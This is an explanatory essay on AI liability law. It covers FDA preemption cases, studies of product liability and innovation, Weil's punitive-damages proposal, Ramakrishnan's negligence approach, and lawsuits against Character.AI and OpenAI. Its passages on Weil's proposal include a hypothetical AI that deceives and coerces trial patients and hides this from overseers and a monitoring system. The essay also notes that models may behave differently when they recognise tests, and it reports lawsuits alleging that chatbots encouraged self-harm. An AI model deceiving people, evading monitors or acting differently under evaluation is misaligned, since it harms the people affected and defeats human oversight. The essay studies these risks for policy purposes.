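*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery while a doctor was inflating it beyond the pressure limit on its label. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its strictest review for devices, which requires scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that Riegel could not sue under state law over a design and label that the agency had reviewed. The federal device statute bars states from imposing requirements that differ from or add to federal ones, and the Court treated a jury's verdict as such a requirement.

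The Court reasoned that the FDA considers everyone who might use a device, including the patients it saves, while a jury sees one injured person and may condemn a design that does more good than harm.

*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned Phenergan, a drug for nausea. A clinic injected it into Diana Levine's arm by a risky method, the drug entered an artery, and she lost her hand and forearm to gangrene. The FDA had approved the label, which warned of the danger but did not rule out the method. The Court held six to three that Levine could sue, because the drug statute had no clause like the one for devices and FDA rules let a company strengthen a warning without waiting for permission.

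Here the Court emphasised what a company learns after approval. The FDA had limited staff to monitor about 11,000 drugs, and manufacturers had better access to information about their own products. There was evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations after Phenergan injections. Lawsuits could reveal such dangers and give companies a reason to disclose them. A company could still avoid liability by showing clearly that the FDA would have refused the stronger warning. The dissenters argued, much as the *Riegel* majority had, that juries were poorly placed to weigh a drug's risks against its benefits.

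The different statutes explain the different outcomes, but *Wyeth* better describes how information about dangers emerges. Dangers in devices also emerge after approval, which is why the FDA collects injury reports. A sensible compromise would protect a company only against claims about a risk that it had fully disclosed and the agency had actually considered. Congress would need to make a similar judgement about AI if it displaced state AI statutes. It would have less reason to rely on a single review of a frontier model, because users keep finding new things that a model can do.

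### What lawsuits do to safety and innovation

The Court in *Wyeth* assumed that lawsuits make products safer. Shavell, whose model favours combining regulation and liability, doubts that this is true of many widely sold products. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that regulators and the fear of losing customers already push the manufacturers of these products towards safety, so lawsuits can add only a little more. They also argue that lawsuits are expensive, because the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that victims receive.

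Polinsky and Shavell rely on studies of three industries. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but fatal accidents did not fall any faster. A study of car deaths from 1950 to 1988 found that liability had no measurable effect on them. Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

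*The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010), a published reply, calls this evidence far too thin to justify abolishing a body of law. Aircraft and vaccines are unusual products, because a plane must stay in the air to sell at all and biology limits how far a vaccine can be redesigned. The researcher who conducted the car study also examined particular defects and concluded that lawsuits had contributed to most of the improvements and sometimes hastened them. In interviews from 1983, executives said liability influenced their designs more than regulation did, although it often gave them no clear direction.

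Goldberg and Zipursky also point out that if lawsuits and regulation duplicate each other, that is as good a reason to abolish regulation as to abolish lawsuits. Removing lawsuits could also weaken market pressure and regulation, because customers and regulators often learn of dangers from lawsuits. Their deeper objection is that someone wrongfully injured should be able to hold the manufacturer to account, whatever the effect on accident rates. In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell kept to their position.

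The dispute matters less for the worst AI risks than it appears. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, who cannot punish it by buying elsewhere. The victims of an AI-written computer worm would also mostly be strangers to the developer.

Better evidence has since come from medical devices. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies what happened after Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer in the implants and could afford to pay. Suppliers of silicone faced similar suits over breast implants. Implants were a small part of these suppliers' business, and many stopped selling to implant makers.

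Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants to see whether the damage had spread to products that nobody had sued over. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The two groups had followed similar trends until then. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily find other suppliers. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting began to recover four to five years later. Galasso and Luo do not report whether the lost devices would have been safe.

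The paper suggests that AI could face the same problem. Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells one general-purpose input to many industries. If a small medical company built a product on its model, injured patients and went bankrupt, the patients would have good reason to sue the developer. The developer might then refuse to serve hospitals. But the exemption that suited DuPont would suit a frontier developer less well, because the developer designs the part of the product most likely to fail.

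Lawsuits against the makers themselves do less damage. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. A company facing a large set of lawsuits over one type of device was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type while the lawsuits lasted, which was about seven years on average. Applications recovered after the lawsuits ended, and the company's other products did not suffer. Companies may delay partly because a plaintiff can use a safer redesign as evidence that the original was defective.

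Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits appeared safer, because deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with them. Companies also filed more safety-related patents while the lawsuits lasted. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because Galasso and Luo had no figures on how many patients used each device and so could not measure the risk per patient.

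They also found that courts depend on what the regulator publishes. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA collected 5.8 million reports of device problems in a database hidden from the public. Lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but hidden reports had no such effect. After *Riegel*, lawsuits over devices with full approval fell compared with those over other high-risk devices. An agency that collected AI incident reports in confidence could likewise keep victims from learning that others had suffered the same harm.

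### An approval trial for a general-purpose model

A drug trial tests a fixed substance, for a stated use, against an outcome that doctors can count. A general-purpose model has no single use, so a regulator would have to choose which dangers to test for and set a limit for each before testing began. To learn whether a model helps amateurs write a computer worm, for example, researchers could give two randomly chosen groups of amateurs that task in a sealed network, with one group using the model and the other using ordinary web search. The regulator would refuse approval if the group using the model did better by more than the limit.

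Checking for malfunctions would take far more tests. A developer would need about three million tests without a failure to show, by the arithmetic used for drugs, that a model moves money without permission in fewer than one task in a million. At 100 million tasks a day, that rate would still allow 100 failures daily. Computers can run millions of tests much more cheaply than hospitals can recruit patients, but the tests would have to resemble real work and differ from one another. A model may also behave differently when a test is recognisable as one.

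The statistics used in drug trials don't work for deliberate misuse, because side effects strike patients more or less by chance, whereas criminals search for the one request that gets past a safeguard and then share it. The regulator would need skilled attackers with plenty of time and full access to the model, and even if they failed to break it, the regulator could not calculate the remaining risk from that result.

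The developer could pay for the trial, as drug companies do. The Vioxx case suggests that it should have to register each test in advance and hand over every analysis, including unfavorable ones. The thalidomide case suggests that approval should begin before the sale. A developer's own staff may use a powerful model for months before customers see it, and a worm could escape during that time. The regulator would therefore need to approve the first risky experiments and internal uses, then a release to a few customers, and only then a general release.

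Updates would probably be the largest burden. Between 1995 and 2020, device makers filed 888 original applications for the FDA's strictest review and 38,289 supplements for later changes, about 43 for each original. Developers change their models often and connect them to new tools, so the regulator would need a rule specifying which changes require a new trial. The regulator would also have to work quickly. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the FDA's average approval time for a new drug rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, long enough for a frontier model to become obsolete.

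Congress would have to give an agency the power to block a model's release, and the agency would need a way to reverse a mistaken approval. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone within hours, much faster than FDA inspectors could collect bottles of sulfanilamide. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so the trial would have to meet a stricter standard before publication.

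## A proposal to make liability the main instrument

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, the law professor who objects to capping developers' liability, proposes making lawsuits the main means of governing frontier AI. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, his plan combines strict liability for developers, punitive damages for risking a catastrophe too large to insure, and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

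Weil starts from the observation that strangers bear much of the risk of a new model, while neither the developer nor its customers pay for it. Economists often recommend taxing activities that harm others. A carbon tax is practical because officials can estimate the damage that a tonne of carbon dioxide does, although nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, Weil thinks officials could not easily estimate how much risk a developer's decision adds, so they could not tax it accurately, but victims will often be able to trace an injury to a particular model and sue.

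### Why damages cannot deter the worst catastrophes

Liability for a catastrophe deters a company only if somebody could make it pay. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a smaller disaster might stop the courts from working. Even if the courts kept working, the damages could bankrupt the developer and exceed any insurance policy.

In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil said that liability insurance policies usually have a maximum of around $10 billion. The host, Daniel Filan, calculated that this would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that US agencies use. Weil's paper assumed a limit of $1 trillion. In the interview, he suggested starting with a low limit and raising it for any company that could show it had bought more coverage.

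Shavell's model showed that a company is not deterred by harm beyond what it can pay for. Weil would therefore make developers pay for the risk of catastrophe earlier, after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. He calls these accidents near misses or warning shots, but they must hurt somebody, because a court needs a plaintiff. The developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages equal to the expected harm of the catastrophe it had risked. Developers who foresaw these damages would have to treat the risk of catastrophe as a cost, even though no court could collect for the catastrophe itself.

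### The clinical trial example

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. It hides this from the humans in charge and from a less capable AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm and sue.

Ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. But the developer could not have been confident that its system would misbehave in such a limited way. A similar system with larger ambitions might have hidden its behaviour until it could do far more damage. Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is

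0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each of the 100 plaintiffs would then receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. If the jury had put the chance at 0.02% instead, each would receive $2 million in punitive damages.

| | 0.2% chance of catastrophe | 0.02% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected uncompensable harm | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Punitive damages per plaintiff | $20 million | $2 million |
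| Total the developer pays, with compensation | $2.01 billion | $210 million |
| Punitive damages as a multiple of compensation | 200 | 20 |

The patients' injuries are the same in both columns. The $1.8 billion difference comes entirely from which of two very small probabilities the jury chooses, and the jury has no record of past AI catastrophes to guide it.

The full formula, which Weil (2024) explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also allows for different kinds of injury:

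S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive damages, and N is the expected harm that nobody could collect damages for. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. In the clinical trial, CP ÷ CT is $100,000 ÷ $10 million, or one-hundredth.

The last two terms measure how closely the injury is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halved the plaintiff's expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they would cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all compensable injuries. With EP at 0.2 and EA at 1, each patient would receive $4 million instead of $20 million. A developer whose model made an ordinary billing error would therefore owe little or nothing in punitive damages.

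Weil hopes that safety tests can supply the estimate of N. For each route to catastrophe, testers would estimate the chance that the model is capable of taking it and the chance that a capable model would do so, then multiply the two. For example, chances of 2% and 10% give 0.2%. Lowering the second figure to 1% gives 0.02%, so a disagreement about a model's inclinations could produce the whole difference in the table. Weil treats the total across all tested routes as a minimum because testers will miss some routes.

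At trial, each side would call its own experts. Weil told the AXRP podcast that juries don't need to be accurate as long as they aren't biased, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. But this assumes that developers can pay the highest awards. If one jury awards $200 billion against a company worth $100 billion and another awards nothing, the average award is $100 billion but the average payment is only $50 billion.

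Weil also points out that regulators need the same estimate to decide how strict their rules should be, and must make it before anything has gone wrong. A jury knows how the system failed, but his formula uses the risk that a reasonable developer would have seen when it deployed the system, so the jury may use the failure only as evidence of what the developer should have known. This reduces the jury's advantage over a regulator.

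### What legislatures would have to enact

Courts could adopt strict liability for frontier AI without a new statute, because they already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It* compares frontier development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Under the test he uses, the activity must be uncommon and must carry a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. The first condition is easier to establish than the second. Weil argued in an online reply to a critic that training frontier models is clearly uncommon, because it takes so much computing power.

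Punitive damages would require a larger change. Courts normally award them only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, and the US Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation, which is a problem for an award 200 times the compensation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, adds that no court has based punitive damages on harm that never happened. Courts could apply strict liability to AI alone, but they would have to relax the rules on punitive damages for every kind of defendant. Weil believes state courts have the power to do this but thinks legislation is more likely.

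A statute could also set out the liability before the first accident, whereas a court has to wait for a case. Weil says his argument for liability is not an argument for judge-made law. Under a plan to rely mainly on lawsuits, a legislature would therefore first choose the liability standard, authorise the punitive damages and require the insurance. Courts would then decide who was hurt and how much risk the developer took. Weil's original paper also discusses sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which would avoid paying $20 million to a patient who lost $100,000.

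The insurance requirement would apply before training and again before deployment. The amount of cover would depend first on the model's likely capabilities, and later on the capabilities testers had measured. A developer could proceed only if an insurer sold it an affordable policy or its investors provided enough capital to replace one. The requirement would restrain a developer that underestimated the danger, because an insurer would also have to believe the model was safe. It would also make the developer pay something from the start instead of only after an injury.

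Weil admits that requiring insurance is partly regulation. Someone, most obviously an expert agency, would have to decide which capabilities are dangerous, measure them and set the cover for each. Van der Merwe and colleagues think premiums might influence developers more reliably than the distant prospect of a lawsuit. But they note some researchers doubt that insurers monitor their customers well, and that insurers may find it impossible to price risks of such uncertain size. If every insurer refused, a developer could proceed only if its investors put up enough capital.

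### Regulation first or liability first

Van der Merwe and colleagues would give priority to regulation. They want tort law to fill the gap until regulators are in place and to support them afterwards.

One of their reasons is that a victim must prove the developer's conduct caused the injury, which is difficult when other companies have altered the model and a criminal has misused it. Weil expects AI injuries to be easier to trace than climate damage, though not always easy. Strict liability would also spare the victim from showing which careless decision caused the injury, but the victim would still have to discover that a model was involved.

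They also doubt that lawsuits can deal with diffuse harm, such as damage to elections, and Weil mostly agrees. He gives the example of Meta publishing the weights of a powerful model. If terrorists used a modified copy to build a biological weapon, the victims could plausibly sue Meta. But suppose Chinese developers learned from the weights and began to catch up, and OpenAI responded by rushing out a dangerous model. Nobody could hold Meta liable for that, so Weil accepts that publishing weights may need direct regulation.

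Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that legal doctrine will develop too slowly, partly because most plaintiffs settle before a court can rule. Weil again proposes legislation. If a statute set the rule, developers would not need to wait for precedents, and they would change their behaviour because they expected to pay, even before a court had ordered anyone to. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that the threat of long litigation and a settlement can influence a company. Legislation works well for setting the liability standard but less well for setting the size of punitive damages. Legislators cannot specify in advance how likely a particular model is to cause a catastrophe, and if every case settled privately, developers would not learn how juries estimate that risk.

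One concern is that liability could discourage innovation, because developers do not collect all the benefits of their models. If they had to pay for all the harm, they might withhold a model that did the public more good than harm. Weil would still make developers pay for harm, but would reward those benefits through grants, tax credits and prizes. He also argues that regulation discourages more innovation for the same gain in safety, because officials know less than developers and will make some rules too strict and others too lax. Regulators can require only the precautions they know about, whereas a developer that must pay for every injury has a reason to invent better ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that strict liability gives developers an especially clear reason to do more than the rules require.

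### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, has since made a longer case against strict liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026). He argues that courts should govern frontier developers mainly through ordinary negligence, with some extensions.

He doubts that subsidies can solve the problem of innovation. For example, a developer has to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse too often, and a general grant for AI research will not change that decision. Only a subsidy for answering this kind of question would help, and few legislatures could design one for every use of a general-purpose model.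 Under negligence, a court can instead ask whether providing the information was reasonable.

Weil could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan replies that the boundaries would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid without human help seems to qualify, but a model that only finds weaknesses in software may help defenders as much as attackers. He also expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon.

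Ramakrishnan argues that a company that would go bankrupt anyway gains little under strict liability from making a catastrophe less likely or less severe, but can escape liability altogether under negligence by taking reasonable care. He gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that can choose among three safety programmes to prevent a $200 billion catastrophe.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Company's expected damages if strictly liable | Expected harm to society |
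|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

A strictly liable company would choose the basic programme, which costs it $60 million in all. Under negligence, if courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company would choose that instead, because it would pay $50 million and owe no damages. Negligence leads to a better result here, but not to the comprehensive programme, which would be best for society. Even if courts required that programme, the company would save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Weil's punitive damages could make the comprehensive programme worthwhile for the company if near misses were common enough, so this argument is stronger against strict liability alone than against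 his whole plan.

The two also disagree about what negligence law already covers. In a draft from July 2026, Weil argues that a company is negligent only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, so negligence law cannot reach a developer whose model behaves in a way that nobody knew how to predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it knowingly sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks a developer that told a jury it had released a model whose dangers it could not control would invite punitive damages.

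Ramakrishnan finds gaps in negligence law. It protects people mainly against injury and property damage, so a consumer who lost money to a fraudulent AI sales agent might have no claim against the careless developer who built it. A general duty to prevent financial loss would cover far too much, so he proposes a duty to take reasonable care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. The idea has some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), where New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue a bank for carelessly supervising its employee.

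He also proposes a malfunction doctrine. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. Courts already draw similar inferences from some accidents that rarely happen without negligence. The doctrine would help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert independent of the developers.

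Under this doctrine, Weil's 100 patients could probably get their case to a jury without strict liability. They might collect their $10 million, but they would get nothing for the $2 billion risk unless they could show that the developer was reckless.

Ramakrishnan's largest concern is that any form of liability discourages developers from investigating their own models. Strict liability could make this worse when developers decide how to release a model. A developer that provides a model through its own servers keeps records that could help a victim prove what the model did, so it could avoid creating that evidence by publishing the weights instead. Under negligence, choosing this riskier release without good reason would look careless, but strict liability doesn't depend on whether the developer was careless.

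Ramakrishnan wants legislatures to impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm, or that do not hire independent evaluators. He also concludes that lawsuits cannot replace regulators who oversee developers before an accident. Both his proposal and Weil's require legislation. Weil would use it to strengthen lawsuits, and Ramakrishnan would also use it to create a body that can find out what developers know.

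### Frazier's and Ball's doubts about courts

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, supported a federal ban on state AI regulation. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) reports that Frazier argued that different liability rules in each state would stifle innovation and hurt small developers, and that it was too early to rely on tort law while norms for AI were still forming.

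Frazier's concern about differences between states supports a single federal liability law as much as it supports no liability, and Weil's plan allows for such a law. New norms are a greater problem under negligence, where a jury must decide what a reasonable developer would have done, than under strict liability, which avoids that question. Weil objects that displacing state law without replacing it would leave nobody to hold developers accountable.

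Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, is more sympathetic to liability. In *How Should AI Liability Work?*, he accepts that its supporters have a point about the dangers of AI, but compares them to earlier tort reformers who also believed they were doing good. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2025 paper in which he and Ball argued that perhaps the chief task of frontier regulation, for now, is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. Lawsuits work against this aim if, as Ramakrishnan fears, they discourage developers from looking for risks.

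### When no near miss comes first

Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if developers do not expect near misses. If the developer in the clinical trial example had seen only a one in ten chance of a near miss, a $2 billion award would have cost it $200 million in expectation, for a risk that costs society $2 billion. To restore the full incentive, the award would have to be $20 billion, twice the largest policy that Weil thinks insurers usually offer. With a one in a hundred chance, it would have to be $200 billion. If near misses are unlikely enough, the developer could not pay the award either.

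The formula allows for this in principle, because CT is the compensable harm the developer should have expected. But Weil suggests that juries estimate CT from the harm the system has done, which would leave the adjustment out. Compulsory insurance doesn't solve the problem, since insurers charge only for claims they expect to pay.

The most dangerous systems may also be the least likely to give a warning. The clinical trial system revealed itself by deceiving patients for a small goal, but a more capable system might behave well until it could no longer be stopped. Other near misses may produce no valid claim. According to Ramakrishnan, tort law offers no remedy if a model repeatedly breaks into a company's database without damaging anything, even if the company spends heavily on investigating the break-ins and protecting itself. The wider duty of care he proposes could give that company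 a claim, so Weil's scheme would probably work better with it.

A developer might also prevent small failures without making a catastrophe less likely. For instance, it could train the clinical trial system never to deceive patients while leaving it willing to deceive people elsewhere. In comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed this was a potential problem and said juries should give heavy weight to how closely each injury is related to the catastrophe. His formula also offers some protection, because the whole of N falls on whatever compensable injuries remain, but a developer that eliminated all of them would pay nothing.

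An article in Lawfare proposes "shared residual liability", which would not depend on near misses. The other frontier companies would cover damages that the responsible company could not pay, much as in the nuclear industry's pool. The scheme would fail if a catastrophe exceeded the AI industry's combined resources or stopped the courts from working.

No American liability scheme could cover every danger. Foreign developers could ignore US judgments unless their governments agreed to enforce them, and Weil doubts that a treaty between the United States and China is feasible. A government might also nationalise its developers. Even a careful company may be unable to stop another country's intelligence service from stealing its model, so Weil would add security rules and direct government help.

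Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a ruinous judgment might gamble on a riskier model, hoping to earn enough to survive, because it would have little left to lose if that model also caused harm. The punitive damages Weil proposes would make such judgments more common, and the developer might have years to take that risk before the courts resolved the first case.

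## Lawsuits over chatbots: what courts have done so far

Weil and Ramakrishnan mostly discuss accidents that have not happened yet. People who have sued AI developers over physical harm so far usually blame a chatbot for a suicide, a delusion or an attack. The defendants include OpenAI and Google, which build frontier models, so these cases are an early sign of how courts will treat such companies.

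### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were engineers at Google when they developed an early chatbot model called LaMDA. In 2021, they asked to release it publicly, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies. Its app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages twelve and over.

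Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded the Character.AI app on 14 April 2023. Over the next few months he spent more time alone and quit his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. On 28 February 2024, he exchanged messages with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character and died by suicide soon afterwards.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court on 22 October 2024. The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. On 20 May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), she dismissed one claim, for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, and let the others go ahead. The facts above are Garcia's allegations, which no court has tested.

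Florida applies strict products liability only to a "product", and the company argued that its app was a service. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. For instance, they have rejected claims that a video game was defective because it inspired a stabbing. Conway let Garcia use products liability to sue over the app's design, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. The design claims were that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material.

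This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to the Lyft app in one of the cases Conway relied on, in which a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver. A distracting app is dangerous whatever it displays. When a chatbot insists that it is a real person, its manner of speaking is part of both its design and what it tells the user.

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole lawsuit. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but found that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". They had compared the app to video games and social media without showing what it had in common with them. She said she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", which left the question open.

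Free-speech advocates thought the judge should have decided whether chatbot output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues the ruling was wrong. A lawyer for Character.AI, quoted in the Daily Journal, compared the suit to failed claims over songs, films and television. The comparison is somewhat persuasive because people use chatbots to get ideas and information. But treating the output as speech would not end every lawsuit, since the First Amendment allows liability for some speech, such as fraud.

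Conway's ruling on Google matters most for frontier developers. Garcia alleged that Google had invented the underlying model and supplied the app's computing power. Conway held that these allegations were enough to sue Google as the maker of a component, much as patients with jaw implants had sued DuPont. She also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped distribute a defective product, because Google's own researchers had allegedly reported dangers in LaMDA. A developer that licenses its model to a smaller company could therefore face claims over an app it does not run.

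On 15 July 2025, Conway denied the defendants' request to appeal immediately, according to George Mason University (2026). A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with all the defendants. Duffy reported for CNN that they had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The filings contained no admission of liability, and Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms.

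No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's rulings on products and speech. Other judges can follow her reasoning but don't have to.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged and even instructed him in self-harm.

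The Raines make three main claims, which most of the later suits repeat. The first is that ChatGPT's design was defective. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines argue ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. California also lets plaintiffs prove a defect by showing that a design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Neither method requires proof that the company was careless.

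The second claim is failure to warn. The plaintiff must show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. Garcia, for example, said she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known its dangers.

The third is negligence, which requires that the company owed the victim a duty of care. Character Technologies argued that it owed Sewell none, since people ordinarily have no duty to prevent another person's suicide. Conway accepted that the company did not have custody of him in the way a hospital has custody of a patient. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it, and she held that releasing the app could create such a duty.

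OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in a filing on 25 November 2025, OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. A jury could believe all of this and still find that the chatbot contributed to his death, because the test in California is whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and a death can have more than one substantial factor.

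OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). American judges have to settle this question case by case, whereas the European Union's new product liability rules expressly cover software.

Another possible defence is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. It fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the answers. Stan (2026) writes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have already rejected the defence for chatbots, but Conway's order never discusses Section 230. Courts have rejected the defence more clearly in social media cases. Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that in November 2025 a California judge refused to let Section 230 block claims that social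 media platforms had damaged young users' mental health.

### More than fifty lawsuits

In February 2026, a California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, into one proceeding in San Francisco. One judge now manages their shared evidence and legal arguments, though each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. The cases concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the core allegations.

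At a hearing on 24 July, lawyers told the judge that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to at least 50. Swift reported that the litigation could take years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By early September, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits, after 30 new ones over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (Dupré, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026). No trial date or verdict in the combined cases had become public by late November.

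The rulings so far are mostly procedural. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had asked for this because a state court was hearing a similar suit, but the judge reasoned that the state case might not resolve everything. Two courts may therefore examine the same deaths and reach different conclusions.

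The suits over shootings, unlike *Garcia*, raise the question of whether a developer owes a duty to victims who never used its chatbot. A widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow was still contesting OpenAI's free-speech defence in October 2026. A ruling on this duty would be more relevant to frontier misuse than any of the suicide cases, because a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers also injures people with no connection to the model's developer.

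### The attorneys general

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint calls ChatGPT a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and suicides, according to Stan, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Although they filed separately, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that they used the same lawyers and many identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite its app's age rating and an unfulfilled promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They also say it collected children's data without proper consent.

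A state that sues over deceptive marketing usually does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. It can seek penalties and an order changing how the company behaves. But courts in nine states are now considering many of the same claims, and they could give OpenAI conflicting orders.

Private plaintiffs filed five suits the same week. On 13 October, a mother and her two children brought a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's collection of children's data. Plaintiffs filed the other four in the San Francisco court the next day. In one, the family of Mathias Habib, who was 15 and had no history of mental illness, says philosophical conversations with ChatGPT led to his suicide. Two more plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say months of conversations made them psychotic. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) expect these cases to join the combined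 proceeding.

### What the lawsuits revealed and changed

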